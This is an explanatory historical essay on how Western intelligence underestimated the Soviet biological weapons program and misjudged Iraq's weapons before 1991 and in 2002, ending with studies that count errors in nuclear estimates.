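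The yellow rain mistake damaged the better-founded accusation about Sverdlovsk. The Reagan administration presented the two together as proof that the Soviets were breaking the treaty. Scientists who found the yellow rain charge weak had some reason to distrust the Sverdlovsk charge, since both came from the same intelligence agencies. Wampler and Blanton think yellow rain probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, although he also had better reasons for them.

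The administration kept up the pressure in 1986 with a public report from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency said that the scale of Soviet biological work far exceeded any peaceful need and that the Soviets were rapidly applying new biotechnology to weapons. Readers who believed the report knew the outline of the program three years before the first defector arrived.

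### What Pasechnik and Alibek added

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Zilinskas gives March, but The Spectator (1993), the first British publication to name Pasechnik, also dates his arrival to late in the year.

Pasechnik gave British intelligence an insider's account of how the parts of the program fitted together and what they were for, which satellites and rumours could not provide. He explained that Biopreparat's civilian work was a cover and that its scientists were using genetic engineering to develop new pathogens. His evidence was limited because he knew his own institute best and had heard about some high-level decisions only from friends. But it turned a long list of suspicions into a description of an organisation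 that American and British officials could put to Soviet leaders.

Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had run one of its largest production plants, so he knew far more about manufacturing than Pasechnik did. He described a system that could produce huge quantities of several agents if war came. Their accounts together showed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the program.

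Alibek's larger claims need more caution. Smithson reports that the CIA and the Defense Department thought he exaggerated how much the Soviets made or could make each year. American visitors to Stepnogorsk in the 1990s did find enough capacity, by one estimate, to make hundreds of tons of anthrax in less than a year. That supports his claims about the factory's capacity, but not about its output. The bomber forecasts of the 1950s had gone wrong in a similar way, by inferring output from capacity.

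The sources conflict more sharply over missiles. Davis writes that missiles carrying plague were available for launch before 1985, and Alibek described plans to put biological weapons on the SS-18, a heavy ICBM. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the Soviets never completed or tested such a system for the SS-18. Their judgement is safer because they compared many witnesses, and because Biopreparat's staff generally knew much less about war plans than about laboratories. Their history is also less alarming about genetic engineering than the most frightening accounts. Soviet scientists had tested some altered agents by 1990, but the stockpile contained only older, unmodified agents.

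### Denials in the Kremlin

Soviet officials realised what Pasechnik could reveal and argued over how much to admit. Kremlin papers that Hoffman obtained show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans and telling the West that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

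On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. A day later Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the program. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to the world. That summer the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met the American Secretary of State, James Baker, with a prepared answer that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze hinted in his memoirs that he regretted it.

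Gorbachev may have known about the program before Zaikov's letter. The Politburo was discussing biological weapons by November 1986, because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. It set a timetable for destroying the stockpile and the equipment for filling weapons, and the military then extended that timetable into 1990. Yet Smithson, citing Alibek, writes that in early 1987 Gorbachev approved a costly five-year plan for new agents and factories. If both accounts are right, Soviet leaders were removing the evidence that inspectors could most easily recognise while continuing the research.

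The mere prospect of inspections under a different treaty led the Politburo to order the destruction of weapons that the 1972 treaty had already banned. If the 1972 treaty had also provided for inspections, the program might still have continued, but a large stockpile would have been much riskier to keep.

American and British officials preferred to press the Soviet Union about the program privately, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev as he lost power. President George H. W. Bush did not raise it with him at their Malta summit in December 1989, when the future of Germany was more urgent. The two discussed it in private the following June. Keeping the matter private was reasonable, since Gorbachev's fall might have brought the generals to power. But it also spared the Soviet government the embarrassment that might have forced it to tell the truth.

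### Why the inspections stalled

American and British experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Soviet staff continued to lie about what the visitors were seeing, and the visitors left convinced there was more to find.

A full account seemed possible for a time after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told Bush that the Americans had been right about the accident and the treaty, and in April he decreed an end to the program. In September, in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, Russia admitted the violation and promised access to its military laboratories.

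The inspections that followed, known as the trilateral process, never reached those laboratories. Russians could also inspect American and British sites, which Britain had opposed. Russian officials used this arrangement to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also insisted that all sides agree on definitions and detailed rules before anyone visited a Russian military site, and claimed that the lack of such rules had led to false accusations.

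Visits to other sites continued until 1994, and by 1996 the process had ended. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who had run the program but never did. American diplomats who dealt with him were not sure whether he couldn't control those officials or had stopped caring.

Pasechnik and Alibek had shown that the Soviet program existed, but nobody outside Russia could establish whether its military core had closed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that Russia might have kept parts of an offensive program, but that the situation might also be better than outsiders feared. The Russian government has since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union had any offensive program. The treaty also gained no inspection system in those years, because in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to create one.

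### What did the underestimate cost?

The Soviet Union never attacked the West with these weapons, so the main consequence of the error for Western countries was that they ran a risk they did not understand. Zilinskas judges that all the NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack. They could have kept more specialists and invested more in vaccines and disease surveillance, which would also have helped against natural epidemics. The people known to have died from the program's accidents were Soviet citizens.

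The diplomatic consequences are harder to judge. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested about Sverdlovsk six or seven times, and the Soviet government accused them of harming the treaty or endangering better relations. Without an inside source, the administrations could not easily refute the Soviet story about contaminated meat. With better evidence, they might have persuaded more scientists and allies, and might have put biological weapons on the agenda in the late 1980s, when Gorbachev was accepting deep cuts and intrusive inspections for other weapons. But Soviet leaders continued to lie after Pasechnik had told the West a great deal, so earlier knowledge alone would not have ended the program.

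According to the Guardian, Pasechnik's disclosures also had an important influence on how Western analysts later assessed Iraq.

### Moscow's mistake about the American program

While Western governments underestimated the Soviet program, many people inside it believed in an American program that no longer existed. Between 1970 and 1972, the United States destroyed its biological agents and munitions in front of American and foreign journalists. It also began to convert its main laboratories to cancer research. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to see the laboratories. He showed no sign of being impressed and complained that the visit was superficial.

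Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend KGB briefings, where officers said that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to the Soviet account, the United States had closed its military laboratories but moved the work into universities and private companies. Some scientists thought the briefings were crude propaganda. Others may have believed them, because they had no independent information and their own country was doing what the officers accused the Americans of.

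Ordinary American publications could seem to confirm this. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a speculative article on future biological weapons. Zilinskas explains that in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers were likely to read it as a sign of American policy. Smirnov could use such material against generals who wanted to close his program. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces win money for new weapons.

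It is much less certain that the top leaders were deceived. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American program had ended, though they may not have told others. Davis believes the Soviets could not imagine the Americans being foolish enough to give up a working weapon, but Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, described the signing of the treaty as pure cynicism. If the leaders knew the truth, the American withdrawal may have encouraged them to expand their program by offering them an advantage no one else would have. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not settle why the Soviet Union built the program, and any firm answer would be premature while the archives remain closed.

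The United States may have encouraged the Soviet error. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans. They first tried to mislead the Soviets about American research on chemical and biological weapons, but after Nixon's announcement they added a far more dangerous lie, that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive biological program. The deception ended in mid-1971, when an official who had heard about it alerted the National Security Council. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever", and Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake".

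The charge is plausible because the lie reached Moscow during the two years when Soviet officials were deciding to expand the program. But the lie cannot have started their interest. Garthoff found a reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 calling for preparations to match American work on chemical and biological weapons, which was real at the time. No known Politburo paper mentions the false reports, and none of the former scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas questioned had heard of them. The deception probably reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held.

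Even without the American deception, Ovchinnikov would still have wanted money for genetics, and Smirnov would still have wanted to save his program. But they would have had a harder time persuading the sceptical generals if those generals had believed Nixon. The United States had destroyed its stocks in front of witnesses and let Soviet officials into its laboratories, which is more than most states do when they give up a weapon. However, it had also agreed to a treaty that gave the Soviets no right to return and check, and some of its agents had been telling them that the renunciation was false.

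## Why was Iraq's program underestimated before 1991 and overestimated in 2002?

US intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq twice, in opposite directions. In November 1990 they thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that it had come much closer than they had believed. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. It had no such stocks, and its nuclear program had ended in 1991. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March 2003 and never found the weapons they had expected.

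Missing a hidden program before 1991 made analysts reluctant to believe in 2002 that Iraq had nothing left to hide. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a report ordered by President George W. Bush, gives the most detailed account of how this happened. The commission relied for its facts about Iraq's weapons on the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country and questioned former officials after the invasion. Those officials had reasons to lie, but the group worked for governments that badly wanted to find weapons, so its failure to find them is strong evidence that Iraq had none.

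### What inspectors found after the 1991 war

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is usually obtaining the material for its core, such as highly enriched uranium. Iraq had been trying several ways to enrich uranium, including gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter and heavier forms, and a method that used magnets. By 1990 Iraq had built four centrifuges, two of them with foreign help and imported carbon-fibre rotors (the spinning cylinders). American analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program, so they assumed a bomb was many years away.

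After the war, the UN Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition for lifting economic sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected nuclear sites, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the other weapons. Iraqi officials kept moving documents and equipment to hide them. By early summer the IAEA had enough evidence to make Iraq admit to a large enrichment program, though not to all its work on centrifuges.

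The scale of Iraq's biological weapons program became clear only four years after the war. Before the war, American agencies had thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. That August Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, defected. Iraq then declared that it had made 30,165 litres, about thirty times the American figure, and had put some of it in bombs and missile warheads. It also admitted to more work on the nerve agent VX than it had disclosed.

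These revelations were accurate, but they were mostly about the past. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam had ordered Kamil to destroy the undeclared chemical and biological weapons in the summer of 1991, when inspections proved more intrusive than he had expected. Saddam kept a biological plant at Al-Hakam, which UNSCOM had destroyed by the end of 1996. But each new lie that inspectors exposed about the 1980s seemed to show that Iraq was hiding weapons in the 1990s. In June 1998, for example, American tests found traces of VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads from before the war. Analysts took this as further support for their view that Iraq was concealing its present capabilities.

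### From "could" to "has"

For most of the 1990s, the agencies were more careful than their later reputation suggests. In 1997 their nuclear committee estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce material for a bomb. The committee had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted the program, but it could not be certain whether that five-to-seven-year period had already begun.

Intelligence agencies lost their best source on Iraq when UN inspectors left in 1998, after Saddam had stopped cooperating with them. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, argued in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, had come to know more about Iraq than any government did. By the later 1990s, UNSCOM's own methods were leading it to doubt that large stockpiles remained. American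 analysts instinctively assumed that a UN body would be less tough-minded than they were, although they had little new information of their own to challenge it.

As late as December 2000, the agencies saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to revive its nuclear program. They thought Iraq could quickly resume making chemical weapons, but had no evidence of large-scale production. A new source had made them more worried about biological weapons that year.

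The October 2002 estimate was therefore both a sudden change and the result of a long-held assumption. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, explains that committee members requested the estimate in September, while Congress was debating military action. The agencies had never produced a national intelligence estimate devoted to Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programs. They finished this one within weeks, on 1 October.

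*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" and that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. It expressed high confidence in the first judgement and moderate confidence in the second.

| Claim | Main evidence | Dissents in the key judgements | Iraq Survey Group's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
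| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program | Aluminium tubes | State Department; Energy Department on the tubes only | Program ended in 1991; tubes best explained by rockets |
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make more | One informant, Curveball | None | No stocks and no mobile plants |
| Iraq probably had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents and was making more | Tanker trucks in satellite pictures | None | A few old munitions from before 1991; no credible sign of later production |
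| Iraq was developing drones, probably for biological attack | Earlier drone projects | Air Force | Drones for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's 150-kilometre limit | Missile tests and design | None | Correct |

Near the beginning, the agencies also admitted that "we lack specific information on many key aspects" of the Iraqi programs. The public did not see this admission before the war. On 4 October the CIA released an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), whose opening left out both the admission and the words "we judge". It therefore presented analysts' inferences from thin evidence as facts.

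### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of strong aluminium-alloy tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq more likely wanted them as bodies for its 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

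The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) argued that the tubes' alloy, dimensions, price and precise specifications far exceeded what a rocket needed. None of these points held up well. At least fourteen countries had used the same alloy in rockets, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it was doing so too. The dimensions were exactly the same as those of the tubes in Iraq's existing rocket. Iraq was paying up to $17.50 per tube, less than the $19.27 an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department for a less precise version. The department also pointed out that inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign design often demand more precision than they need.

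The conventional weapons experts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center should have noticed that the tubes matched an Iraqi rocket. Instead, the center told the CIA that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the rocket's dimensions, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

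All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes to enrich uranium, but they would have been an odd choice. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes and found them poorly suited to enrichment. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of that size to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department noted that no country seeking its first bomb had ever operated so many. The State Department added that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret.

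The Iraq Survey Group found that shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting cruder tubes from its own factories for the same rockets, which made it harder to explain why it had demanded such precision from foreign suppliers. The group attributed the tight specifications to engineers who were under pressure from a harsh boss and hoped to make the rockets more accurate. It also found that Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited a centrifuge better, and was using them to make rockets.

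Only the State Department dissented from the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and even it thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed with the conclusion, citing other purchases, activity at suspect sites, signs that Iraq was bringing its former nuclear staff back together, and reports that it was seeking African uranium. This position was weak because none of the other agencies gave much weight to the uranium reports, which the State Department called "highly dubious". An Energy Department analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

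The best-known uranium report, about a purchase from Niger, came from forged documents. An Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. In January 2003 Bush cited British intelligence on African uranium in his State of the Union address. When the IAEA received the documents, it quickly found forged signatures, wrong titles and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the reports in early April, after the invasion began.

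### Curveball

Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He was seeking asylum in Germany, where German intelligence questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency passed on nearly 100 reports from him. He described a fleet of vehicles that could make biological agents while evading inspectors, and said he had witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed twelve workers.

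In the 2002 estimate, the agencies wrote that the information on mobile plants came from several sources. Besides their main source, Curveball, they had three others, each of whom had supplied a single report. One recanted in October 2003. The DIA had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again two months later.

There were early reasons to doubt Curveball too. An American officer who met him in May 2000 thought he had a terrible hangover and noticed he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the vehicles took. Analysts suggested Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. In April 2002 another service warned that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it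 also thought much of his reporting was true.

The CIA officer in charge of relations with the Germans later told the commission that at a lunch in autumn 2002 a German official had called Curveball "crazy" and possibly a fabricator. That December one of the officer's subordinates argued at a heated meeting that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his account was detailed, technically sound and supported by another source. The analyst prevailed; the executive assistant who had called the meeting looked to her as the "master" of the case.

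Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, included Curveball's claims in his speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, although he had spent days trying to remove doubtful material. The officer said he had warned both the CIA's director, George Tenet, and its deputy director, John McLaughlin, but both denied it. The commission found that McLaughlin had heard some version of the doubts, perhaps a mild one, but found no evidence that anyone had told Powell.

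After the war, Curveball's former supervisors said that Iraq had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the mobile program began. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the accident. American forces had captured two trailers that the CIA at first called probable biological weapons plants, but they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. It concluded that he had probably lied to win permanent asylum, and found no evidence that Iraqi exile groups had coached him.

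### Tanker trucks and chemical weapons

In early 2002 the agencies thought Iraq had 10 to 100 tons of chemical agents, mainly because Iraq could not account for everything it had once owned. By October they had raised their estimate to 100 to 500 tons and said Iraq had added much of it in the past year. They still had "little specific information" on the stockpile, and based the upper limit partly on its size before the Gulf War.

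Analysts believed that Iraq was producing chemical weapons again chiefly because of satellite pictures of a distinctive tanker truck. Iraq had used such trucks when it moved chemical weapons in the 1980s, and analysts now saw them at about eleven sites, including ammunition depots. They assumed that the trucks indicated chemical weapons. From the number of trucks, they inferred that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces, and therefore that its factories must have restarted production. Both inferences depended on the assumption about the trucks, but Iraq could have been using them to carry water or fight fires while it moved ordinary ammunition.

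The apparent increase in activity may also have come from an increase in photography. The United States began photographing suspect Iraqi sites much more often in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see the movements. Some of the analysts did not know that the satellites' schedule had changed. Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious-looking sites, had not been photographed regularly before, so nobody could know how much truck traffic was normal there. After the war, government imagery analysts reviewed the pictures of Al Musayyib and concluded that they showed ordinary maintenance and supply work.

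The supporting reports from informants were poor. Analysts accepted the parts of one defector's account that seemed plausible, even though he had also claimed that Iraq possessed a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon, which they recognised as absurd. Another source described a castor-oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans are a source of ricin, not sarin, but analysts assumed that he had meant both poisons.

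The errors also reinforced one another. One CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons had been "built on" the confidence about biological ones. Some of his colleagues had doubted that Iraq had a large chemical stockpile, but they reasoned that a government with secret mobile plants for making biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons as well. Curveball's false reports about the mobile plants therefore also misled them about chemical weapons, on which he had reported very little.

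### Drones and a map of America

Before the Gulf War, Iraq had tried to turn fighter jets into pilotless aircraft that would spray biological agents. Analysts suspected that a later project, using training jets, had the same purpose. When that project faltered, they assumed that Iraq's new small drones were meant to do the same job. Only one human source said so directly. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, writing that their small size strongly suggested that Iraq wanted them mainly for reconnaissance, which proved correct.

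The agencies also warned that the drones might threaten the United States, because an Iraqi buyer had ordered mapping software covering the fifty states. The buyer said he had added it by mistake when ordering autopilots. A CIA analyst at first thought he was lying, since the seller's website listed the two products separately, but then found that an earlier version of the site matched his story. Some analysts asked for softer wording in the estimate. Their concerns reached Tenet only after the agency heads had finished their meeting, and he did not change the text. Bush repeated the warning in a speech on 7 October. By early March 2003 the CIA was telling senior officials that the order might have been accidental.

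The agencies did better on missiles. They correctly judged that Iraq was building missiles with a longer range than the UN allowed, although they wrongly thought it had kept some older Scuds. Outsiders can observe missile tests from a distance, but they can't tell from a picture of a drone what its owner plans to load into it.

### Why Saddam did not clear himself

Saddam wanted to end the sanctions, and after 1991 he had little to lose by showing inspectors that the weapons were gone. But his government had destroyed the weapons in secret and kept few records, so it could not easily prove what it had done. It had also lied before, so when it released a large collection of documents after Kamil's defection, inspectors took them as proof that it had been holding back and probably still was.

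The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam was afraid of looking weak, above all to Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in that war, and that fear of them had helped to stop the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. He therefore wanted outsiders to remain unsure whether Iraq still had banned weapons. His government repeatedly said that it had none, but it kept the doubt alive, mainly by obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this.

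Very few Iraqis could have told the Americans the truth, because perhaps six or seven senior officials knew of Saddam's decision to halt the programs. In December 2002 he told his generals that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, which surprised them, and some still expected a hidden stock to appear once the fighting began.

A few informants told American intelligence before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. One said Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East, and the Iraq Survey Group later reached a similar conclusion. CIA officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape the sanctions.

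### What inspectors could show in 2002 and 2003

Under threat of war, Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, but they had less than four months to work. The IAEA again handled nuclear matters, and a new UN body led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix replaced UNSCOM.

The inspectors were good at testing specific claims. The IAEA examined the rocket program and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and it exposed the Niger forgeries. In early March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Blix's inspectors visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles. They also found that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range, and they began supervising its destruction.

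The inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no weapons left. According to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*, they still could not account for some of its old chemical and biological weapons. They also could not rule out a mobile laboratory by searching buildings. Blix told the Security Council that he needed months more.

Even so, the results should have lowered American confidence more than they did, because inspectors were now visiting places that US intelligence had suggested. The CIA had treated earlier failed searches as evidence of concealment, writing of the mobile plants in a memorandum for a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". Analysts had made the opposite mistake in 1990, when they took the lack of visible evidence as a sign that Iraq had no coordinated nuclear program. In both cases, they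 failed to ask how likely their sources were to reveal a program if it existed. That likelihood was probably low in 1990. It was much higher by March 2003, when inspectors were at the suspected sites, at least for nuclear work, which requires large plants and a lot of electricity.

### Three inquiries

The US Senate intelligence committee (July 2004), Britain's Butler review (July 2004) and the Silberman-Robb Commission (March 2005) all found that the intelligence had been much weaker than the conclusions drawn from it. The Senate committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, which led analysts to ignore or reinterpret contrary evidence. The Silberman-Robb Commission agreed and added a detailed account of Curveball. It considered the original suspicion reasonable, but found that analysts grew so sure of it that they required proof that Iraq did not have weapons.

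Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reached a similar verdict on British intelligence. His review found that several of Britain's main human sources were unreliable, and that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had relied on the intelligence more heavily than its quality justified. It especially criticized the dossier's claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes, which did not specify the kind of weapon.

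The inquiries differed most clearly on uranium. Butler concluded that Britain had other intelligence about an Iraqi approach to Niger in 1999, and that Bush's remark in the State of the Union address was therefore "well-founded". The CIA decided in June 2003 that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had done so after 1991, and it did find a document recording that Iraq had turned down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium. Butler was judging whether the British had grounds for their claim, and they may have had them, but the later evidence suggests that the claim was false.

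The inquiries also had different tasks. Butler could compare the intelligence with the government's public use of it, but the Silberman-Robb Commission had no mandate to study how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate committee left that question for a second investigation, which found in 2008 that officials' statements about Iraqi weapons had generally reflected the estimates but often omitted the uncertainties and disagreements.

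The commission looked for evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their findings and found none. Three Democratic senators had claimed otherwise in 2004, saying that officials had repeatedly sent analysts back to revise their judgements. Laipson thought the commission had framed the issue too narrowly. Few analysts would say that they had altered a sentence under orders, but they worked for an administration that was sure of its own views and openly scornful of different ones. If they sensed that war was coming, they may also have felt a duty to warn the troops of the worst they might face, which would have raised the estimate without any pressure from officials.

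Political pressure cannot fully explain the 2002 overestimate, since French, German and other intelligence services whose governments opposed the war also thought Iraq probably had some banned weapons. Pressure may help explain why the American agencies became much more certain in 2002 despite learning little that was new.

### Would better analysis have reached the right answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that better analysis would have lowered the agencies' confidence without reversing their conclusion. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had lied about his programs for years and was obstructing inspectors despite the great harm to his country. An analyst who weighed all this carefully in 2002 would still have thought that Saddam probably had something to hide. Jervis suspected that the official investigators, who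 knew the answer, had made the failure look more avoidable than it was.

The commission's own findings mostly support him. It said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know, and it doubted that even a serious study of Saddam's motives would have led them to the truth.

Jervis's argument is strong for chemical and biological weapons. Without Curveball and the trucks, the agencies would have kept roughly their 2000 view that Iraq could resume production quickly and might have kept some old stocks. That estimate would still have been too high, but it was a reasonable reading of the evidence.

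It is less convincing for the nuclear program. The Energy Department had good technical grounds for rejecting the tubes as evidence, and the other agencies had good reason to give the uranium reports little weight. If the agencies had combined these objections, the remaining evidence would have been some purchases of ordinary industrial equipment, the movement of former staff and ambiguous building work. The State Department considered that evidence and found it inadequate. Careful analysis before the war could have supported a different conclusion on the question that mattered most to many people in Washington.

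### Did the estimate cause the invasion?

The Bush administration's main public justification for the invasion was Iraq's weapons. Congress authorised the use of force on 10 and 11 October 2002, less than two weeks after the agencies completed the estimate. Powell's speech at the UN drew on the same sources as the estimate. On this view, false intelligence led the United States into a war that killed about 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

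Others argue that the administration used intelligence to justify a choice it had already made. Paul Pillar, who was then responsible for intelligence analysis on the Middle East, made this argument in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006). The White House did not ask for the 2002 estimate. According to a leaked British record, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reported in July 2002, after a visit to Washington, that officials there regarded war as inevitable and were fitting the intelligence to the policy.

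The timing supports Pillar, because officials had been planning for a possible war since late 2001, so an estimate from October 2002 cannot have given them the idea. They also showed little interest in contrary evidence. Carl Ford, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the commission that he had discussed with senior officials the possibility that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear program, but there is no sign that this slowed them down. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several of them thought that even a small chance of Iraq giving such weapons to terrorists was unacceptable, and some also hoped that removing Saddam would transform the Middle East.

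But officials did have some intelligence when they decided to go to war. They had heard for a decade that Iraq was probably hiding weapons, and most believed it. Without that belief they would have found the war much harder to defend, even to themselves, so this older belief mattered more to their decision than the estimate did.

The estimate probably did more to persuade people outside the administration. If the agencies had told Congress in October 2002 that Iraq might have some old chemical weapons, that its biological program was uncertain and that they saw no convincing evidence of a nuclear one, more members would have voted against the war. Congress might still have authorized it, because the margins were large and many members feared looking weak a year after the September 11 attacks. In Britain, where the government's legal case rested on Iraq's failure to disarm, an honest account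 of the evidence would have made it harder for Tony Blair, the prime minister, to join the invasion. It would also have strengthened the argument for giving Blix his extra months, the most realistic chance of discovering the error before the war.

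## Which error is more common, and what produces it?

The Soviet and Iraqi cases include large errors in both directions, but they are famous because so much went wrong, so they cannot show how often intelligence agencies misjudge a rival's weapons or whether overestimates are more common than underestimates. Several researchers have counted larger sets of estimates to find out, but their results conflict, largely because they counted different things.

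### Counts of nuclear estimates

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programs with what is now known about them. They presented an early version of the study, *Misunderestimation*, at a conference in 2006 and published the study in 2014. They counted twenty-five states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons and examined sixteen. They then tested whether government policy, culture, or the intelligence agencies' organisation and institutions could explain the errors.

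Summarising the results in 2010, Montgomery said the United States had overestimated nine of the sixteen programs, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran (Koch, *Weapons grade*, a University of Chicago magazine article). He and Mount blamed policy more than anything else, because analysts tended to see a more advanced program when their government was already treating the country as an enemy.

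Montgomery's main example was North Korea. In the 1990s, when the United States had some diplomatic contact with the country, analysts thought it could make a few plutonium bombs. After relations worsened in the early 2000s, analysts began to warn of a second program, which used centrifuges to enrich uranium. Montgomery doubted this warning. But in November 2010, a few months after his talk, North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall of what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. The program was real, though the analysts may have exaggerated how far it had got by 2002. Any count of such misjudgments can therefore change when new evidence appears.

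Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German intelligence records from the Cold War and reached nearly the opposite result. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website, he calculated that American and British estimates of nuclear programs were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The CIA, for example, missed Israel's nuclear program at Dimona, and other agencies did worse, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*.

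Both results could be right. Montgomery's count gives each country a single verdict, so one bad overestimate can outweigh years of accurate assessments. Bollfrass scored assessments one by one, and in many of them analysts concluded only that a state could build a bomb but had not decided to. Such a judgement is often correct but not very informative. Montgomery and Mount also chose their cases from states that had probably sought nuclear weapons, so they left out the many states that analysts rightly believed had no program, and any that analysts wrongly suspected of having one.

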